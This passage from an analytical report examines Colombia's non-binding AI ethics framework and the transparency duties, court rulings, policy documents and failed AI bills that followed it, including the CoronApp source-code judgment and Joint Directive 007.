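A register could not have made everything public. Gutiérrez pointed out that Law 2294 of 2023 imposes confidentiality on the algorithm that estimates people's incomes to determine who is eligible for social programmes. The government could still list such a system and publish its error rates, but the people it affects cannot inspect how it works. Some disclosure now happens through separate instruments, such as the mandatory declaration that the national Agency for Territorial Renewal introduced in 2026, which is recorded on the Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Declaration* page.

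### Sandboxes for AI, privacy and finance

CONPES 3975 had also called for regulatory sandboxes, and the government produced a conceptual model for designing AI sandboxes. Muñoz and colleagues explain that in a supervised trial, ethical risks can appear early, when few people are exposed to them. The company can then correct the product, and the regulator learns whether the existing rules are suitable. A sandbox could supply some of the evidence that Guío wanted before the country decided on regulation.

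A conceptual model guides the design of trials but does not itself test any AI system. Muñoz and colleagues' Colombian example is the financial technology sandbox, where financial institutions could test deposits and withdrawals through cryptocurrency exchange platforms. They say it helped the industry examine the advantages and risks of these transactions, citing a 2020 source from Colombia Fintech, the industry's own association. Their description includes no AI system and no test of the framework's principles. The trial may show that Colombian regulators can run a sandbox, but it provides no evidence on whether a sandbox makes AI more ethical.

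The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, Colombia's data protection authority, set up a different sandbox for privacy by design in AI projects, which means building data protection into a system from the start. Privacy is much closer to the framework's concerns than cryptocurrency payments are, because it is one of the framework's nine principles.

Muñoz and colleagues recommended following the example of a similar project in Norway, where the data protection agency offers companies and public bodies free guidance on handling personal data so they can adjust an AI system while still developing it. Such guidance could make the privacy principle easier to apply, but a privacy sandbox would not necessarily test for discrimination or measure how often a model makes mistakes.

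## Does the framework bind anyone, and what has been added since?

The framework is not binding. The final text describes it as a "guía no obligatoria" (non-mandatory guide) for the national public sector. Since 2021, the Presidency, the Constitutional Court and two oversight bodies have created duties on some of the same subjects, mainly transparency. Congress has debated several general AI bills but has not passed any.

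### The argument over voluntary rules

The framework's own team favoured voluntary rules because they adapt quickly and do not deter use. The technology industry later made a similar case against binding rules. *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* (Lozano, 2026) reports that the industry's trade association asked Congress to shelve the government's AI bill because 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and only 2.4% of those use AI.

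These figures don't show that a law would deter anyone from using AI. Few small firms were using it even when Colombia had no general AI law, so something else must have held them back. The figures also cover private companies, while the framework mainly addresses public bodies.

Critics reply that rights need enforceable duties. In *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio*, Ulrich Astaiza compares AI with the legal profession, where Law 1123 of 2007 sets ethical duties and penalties ranging from a reprimand to losing the right to practise. He wants Congress to write a similar code for the people who build AI. The comparison is limited because programmers don't need a licence to work, so they can't be punished by losing it. Fines or an order to withdraw the system would be closer equivalents.

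His better argument concerns what he calls the defective algorithm, a program whose results violate the Constitution even though it may be technically sound and do what its creator intended. An example would be a model that saved a city money by screening out disabled applicants. Its owner has no commercial or technical reason to fix it, so advice alone is unlikely to help.

Colombia already had laws on data protection and access to public information, so Ulrich Astaiza's further claim of a total absence of rules on the harm algorithms do goes too far. A citizen eventually used the access to information law to win a case about a government app.

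### What the Presidency made compulsory

Presidential Directive 03 of 2021 covers cloud services, AI, digital security and data management. Universidad de los Andes' repository entry *Guidelines for the Use of Cloud Services, Artificial Intelligence, Digital Security* lists it as mandatory and still in force for the national executive branch. Entities with AI projects must document their decisions, manage risks and ensure transparency. The directive also encourages regulatory sandboxes and training, and highlights ethical principles and an inclusive approach.

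The president's directive turned part of the framework's subject matter into an instruction to his own administration, but its effect was narrow. According to the repository, the directive requires documentation, risk management and transparency but only highlights ethical principles. It does not apply to the courts, Congress, departments or cities, and it covers AI systems from planning to evaluation but not their withdrawal. The dashboard's six entries suggest that few entities felt much pressure to comply even with the transparency requirement.

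Decree 1263 of 2022 sets guidelines and standards for the digital transformation of public bodies. CONPES reports that the decree repeated some of the framework's content, but CONPES does not specify which parts. A decree has legal force, so the framework's voluntary status matters less for those parts.

### The government's verdict on the framework

The Petro government approved a national AI policy, CONPES 4144, on 14 February 2025. It has 106 actions planned up to 2030, at a cost of about 479 billion pesos. Ethics and governance is the first of its six areas.

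According to the policy, the framework predates the surge in AI use, especially generative AI, and the country has no tools to encourage, verify or measure the application of the framework's principles. CONPES dates the framework to March 2021, which fits an intermediate version better than the final text of October, but both criticisms apply to either version.

The lack of measurement is the more damaging of the two. Although a government can add a chapter on chatbots to an old guide, it cannot go back and collect the evidence on which Guío Español's case for ethics before regulation depended. More than three years after publication, the state had no way of knowing how many entities applied the principles.

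CONPES partly blames weak institutions. A 2023 decree changed the structure and scope of the committees that had coordinated digital policy. That year the government formed an inter-agency AI group with members from the Presidency, the planning department, two ministries and the foreign office, but the group had no formal status. CONPES asks for bodies with clear powers to promote the principles and check compliance. It plans ways to check compliance in both the public and private sectors.

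The policy's measures include an update of the 2021 framework, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Colombia's national AI policy*. The science ministry's AI roadmap of February 2024 had already proposed ethical audits and new ethical standards to strengthen the existing ones.

The Presidency later published *Uso responsable de la IA*, an ethics guide for public entities that describes itself as a step towards binding rules. Its six principles differ from the framework's nine. It is unclear whether the guide is the update that CONPES planned, and publishing a new voluntary guide does not in itself withdraw the earlier voluntary framework. UNESCO's readiness assessment of Colombia, published in October 2025, does not change the framework's legal status either, because it only assesses how prepared the country is to apply the UNESCO Recommendation.

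### The CoronApp judgment

The strongest legal development came from a dispute that began while the framework was still a draft. On 6 August 2020, Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía asked the National Digital Agency for the source code of CoronApp, the government's pandemic app, and the record of changes to it. The agency refused on 14 October, although the 2020 draft advised state bodies to prefer open-source systems.

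Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-067 de 2025* (2025) sets out the arguments against publishing CoronApp's code. The agency said that publication could expose users' personal data, and it cited the copyright of the National Institute of Health. It also called the app unfinished and said it would consider releasing the code once it was finished. The institute added that attackers could exploit the code and harm public health and national security. CoronApp had almost 13.5 million downloads and 3.8 million active users by December 2020, so a security flaw could have affected many people.

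Upegui answered that source code is a set of instructions and contains no personal data. He compared it to the service protocols that state bodies already have to publish, which set out the steps officials follow when they deal with the public. He also argued that the agency could not call the app unfinished when millions of people were using it. He filed a *tutela*, a fast-track action for protecting constitutional rights, and lost in two courts in early 2021.

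The Constitutional Court ruled for him on 26 February 2025. The transparency law, Law 1712 of 2014, requires an authority that withholds information to identify the legal basis for secrecy and prove that disclosure would cause a present, real, probable and specific harm that outweighs the benefit. The Court found that the authorities had done neither. They could have protected personal data by storing it separately and controlling access with passwords and credentials. The Court also criticised the lower judges for accepting technical complexity and doubt as reasons for secrecy. OlarteMoure's *Algorithmic transparency* reports that the Court ordered disclosure of the code.

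The Court also held, beyond the case of the app, that algorithmic transparency is "an essential element" of the right of access to public information, whether the state publishes information on its own initiative or answers a request. It defined this transparency as giving people enough information to know how a system operates and to assess its performance.

The Court divided meaningful transparency into accessibility and explicability. Accessibility means allowing outside audits or inspections, because publishing technical material is not enough for people who can't understand it. Explicability means that people can understand, in simple and concrete language, how a system reached a particular result. The 2020 draft required less when a system was a black box.

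In its fourth order, the Court gave the National Digital Agency and offices designated by the Procurator General and the Ombudsman six months to issue minimum standards for automated decision systems across the state.

In its summary of the decision, the Court relies on the right of access to information and Law 1712, the transparency law, and does not mention the framework. The Court used Canada's rules on automated decisions and the European Union's data protection regulation to illustrate meaningful transparency. Upegui relied on the Constitution, earlier rulings and the transparency law.

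The case doesn't fully support either side of the argument over voluntary rules. Upegui won an enforceable order without any AI law, but he got it from a binding statute, not from ethical guidance. He also waited more than four and a half years, which makes the remedy of little use to someone who needs to know how an app works during an emergency.

### The duties in Joint Directive 007

The Procurator General, whose office disciplines public officials, and the Ombudsman, who defends human rights, issued the standards on 30 September 2025. The National Digital Agency, which had refused Upegui's request, gave technical support. Procuraduría General de la Nación y Defensoría del Pueblo's *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (2025) applies to everyone with duties under the transparency law:

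- public entities in every branch and at every level, from ministries to municipalities
- independent and oversight bodies
- private individuals and companies that perform public functions or provide public services, for information about that work
- political parties and organisations that manage public funds.

This group is much wider than the national executive bodies covered by Presidential Directive 03. Courts, city halls and private companies running public services all have to comply.

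The standards cover AI systems and simpler automated tools that assist or replace human judgement in a decision. They also cover any application that collects location or other sensitive data to trace contacts and monitor risks, even if it contains no AI. The definition of automated decision systems excludes ordinary payment software, open data portals and systems that only store information.

| Type of system | What the responsible body must do |
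|---|---|
| Any covered system | Publish its name, purpose, role, status, developer, types of data and use of personal data, with contacts for questions and objections; update this every year |
| Sensitive uses, such as allocating benefits, predicting crime or fraud, profiling people, diagnosing disease or serving children | Analyse the likely impact before deployment; also publish the main findings, decision criteria, reasons for using the system, training data, safeguards and the procedure for objections |
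| Chatbots with AI or process automation | Tell users before the conversation starts that they are dealing with an automated system |
| Systems that reuse code | Identify the original system and explain why the body reused its code |
| Withdrawn or suspended systems | Announce the withdrawal within three months, with the date and reasons |

A city that plans to use a model to rank families for a housing subsidy, for example, must first analyse the model's impact and publish the main findings, including possible bias. It must also name the office that handles objections and give deadlines for a reply.

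Anyone may request the source code of a state system. The state body decides case by case whether to release it or to give a meaningful explanation in plain language. To refuse information, it must prove that a specific legal exception applies and that the probable harm exceeds the public interest in access. Cost is not a ground for refusal, so an agency could not use the draft's "smart explanation" tool to avoid answering a request because it would be expensive. Anyone who receives the code must sign a commitment not to sell it, cause damage with it or pass it off as their own.

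Every entity covered by the directive must also complete an annual survey about its systems, and the oversight bodies must publish the combined results each March. An entity could stay off the dashboard unnoticed, but because all of them must answer the survey, the oversight bodies can see which ones haven't.

#### How far the duties go

The directive defines directives as binding within the public administration, although they do not directly create rights or obligations the way an individual administrative act does. Public bodies had until 30 March 2026 to comply, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Principio de Transparencia Algorítmica en el sector público* (2025).

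Enforcement is less clear. Under the articles on source code, a citizen who misuses the code may face civil, criminal or administrative penalties, but the articles on publication set no penalty for an agency that publishes nothing. Officials are still more exposed to sanctions than under the framework, because the Procurator General has general disciplinary powers and the transparency law puts the oversight bodies in charge of compliance. The directive itself emphasises training, technical help and monitoring.

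Some duties are also weaker than the Court's reasoning suggests. The Court linked accessibility to outside audits, yet auditing a system once it is running is optional. Contracts must include clauses that urge, but do not oblige, suppliers to provide the required information. Bodies describe their decision criteria only as far as this does not compromise trade secrets, intellectual property or security. That leaves room for the same dispute as the 2020 draft's exception for business confidentiality. The list of required information also omits error rates and costs, though the dashboard included costs.

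Karisma (2025) criticised an earlier draft for making copyright the first principle of interpretation. It pointed out that copyright had been given as a reason for refusing access in the CoronApp case, and wanted the principle limited to requests for source code. The final directive's seven principles begin with the primacy of fundamental rights and do not include copyright. Karisma asked for this change, although other participants may have wanted it too.

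The framework appears in one sentence of the preamble, which describes it as a product of Colombia's adherence to the OECD recommendation. The articles that create the duties cite Law 1712 and the Court's judgment instead. A public body can therefore meet those duties without consulting the framework, and following the framework would not excuse a failure to publish.

### The AI bills and the new government

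Transparency duties let people find out about a system, but they do not prohibit any use of AI. The Petro government tried to prohibit some uses with Bill 043 of 2025. Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos*, also by Lozano, compares the bill's risk levels to a traffic light. The bill would have banned covert manipulation, social scoring and real-time facial recognition in public spaces, though a judge could have authorised facial recognition in an urgent case such as a search for a missing person. Systems for hiring, state subsidies or predicting reoffending would have faced strict supervision, while an ordinary chatbot would have faced little more than a duty to disclose that it was AI.

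These bans would have filled a gap in the principles. The bill also provided for test zones, an expert advisory council, a supervisory authority led by the science ministry, and civil and criminal liability for misuse.

In September 2025, President Petro asked Congress to treat the bill as urgent. But it lapsed without a vote on 19 June 2026, because Congress must shelve any bill it does not finish within two legislative years. Another general bill had lapsed in the same way about a year earlier.

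Members of Petro's party then introduced Bill 025 of 2026 in the House of Representatives. In Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), Adolfo Gómez, a lawyer at Garrigues, says the bill largely repeats the previous text, with some changes to the principles on local knowledge and free competition. Congress has to start the debates over. In October, Lozano counted two new bills in progress, the one in the House and another from Senator John Amaya Rodríguez, although the Revista Raya article had mentioned at least three a month earlier.

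Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, accepts that the country needs rules but doubts that it could enforce the ones in the bill, which would require impact assessments, human oversight and monitoring, with sanctions for non-compliance. The government would need the expertise, information and budget to check compliance. A small Colombian company that uses a foreign model without access to its training data or internal documentation could also face duties that only the foreign developer can meet. The 2020 draft's rule on responsibility after deployment had a similar problem.

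Arias Rivera's objection is serious, but it does not favour voluntary rules, because the framework also had no one to check compliance, as CONPES acknowledged. The objection supports passing a narrower law that gives each duty to the party able to carry it out, and funding the regulator. Arias Rivera also questions how much discretion the bill leaves to the executive, since the science ministry could update the list of high-risk uses after a public consultation.

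President Abelardo de la Espriella took office in August 2026. Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, a lawyer outside the government, told Semana that he expected the new government not to support the bill in its current form because it could harm the sector. The government's own announcements that autumn were about AI adoption. Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026) reports that he plans to make AI a state policy and wants a smaller, more efficient state. He appointed David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, as an unpaid adviser. The technology minister, Alexandra Falla Zerrate, called for faster AI adoption, according to Grupo de Diarios América's *MinTIC pide acelerar adopción de la IA* (2026). Neither report gives a government position on Bill 025 or mentions the 2021 framework.

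By late November, Colombia Compra Eficiente, the national procurement agency, had drafted a guide for bringing AI into state contracting (El Espectador, *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal*, 2026).
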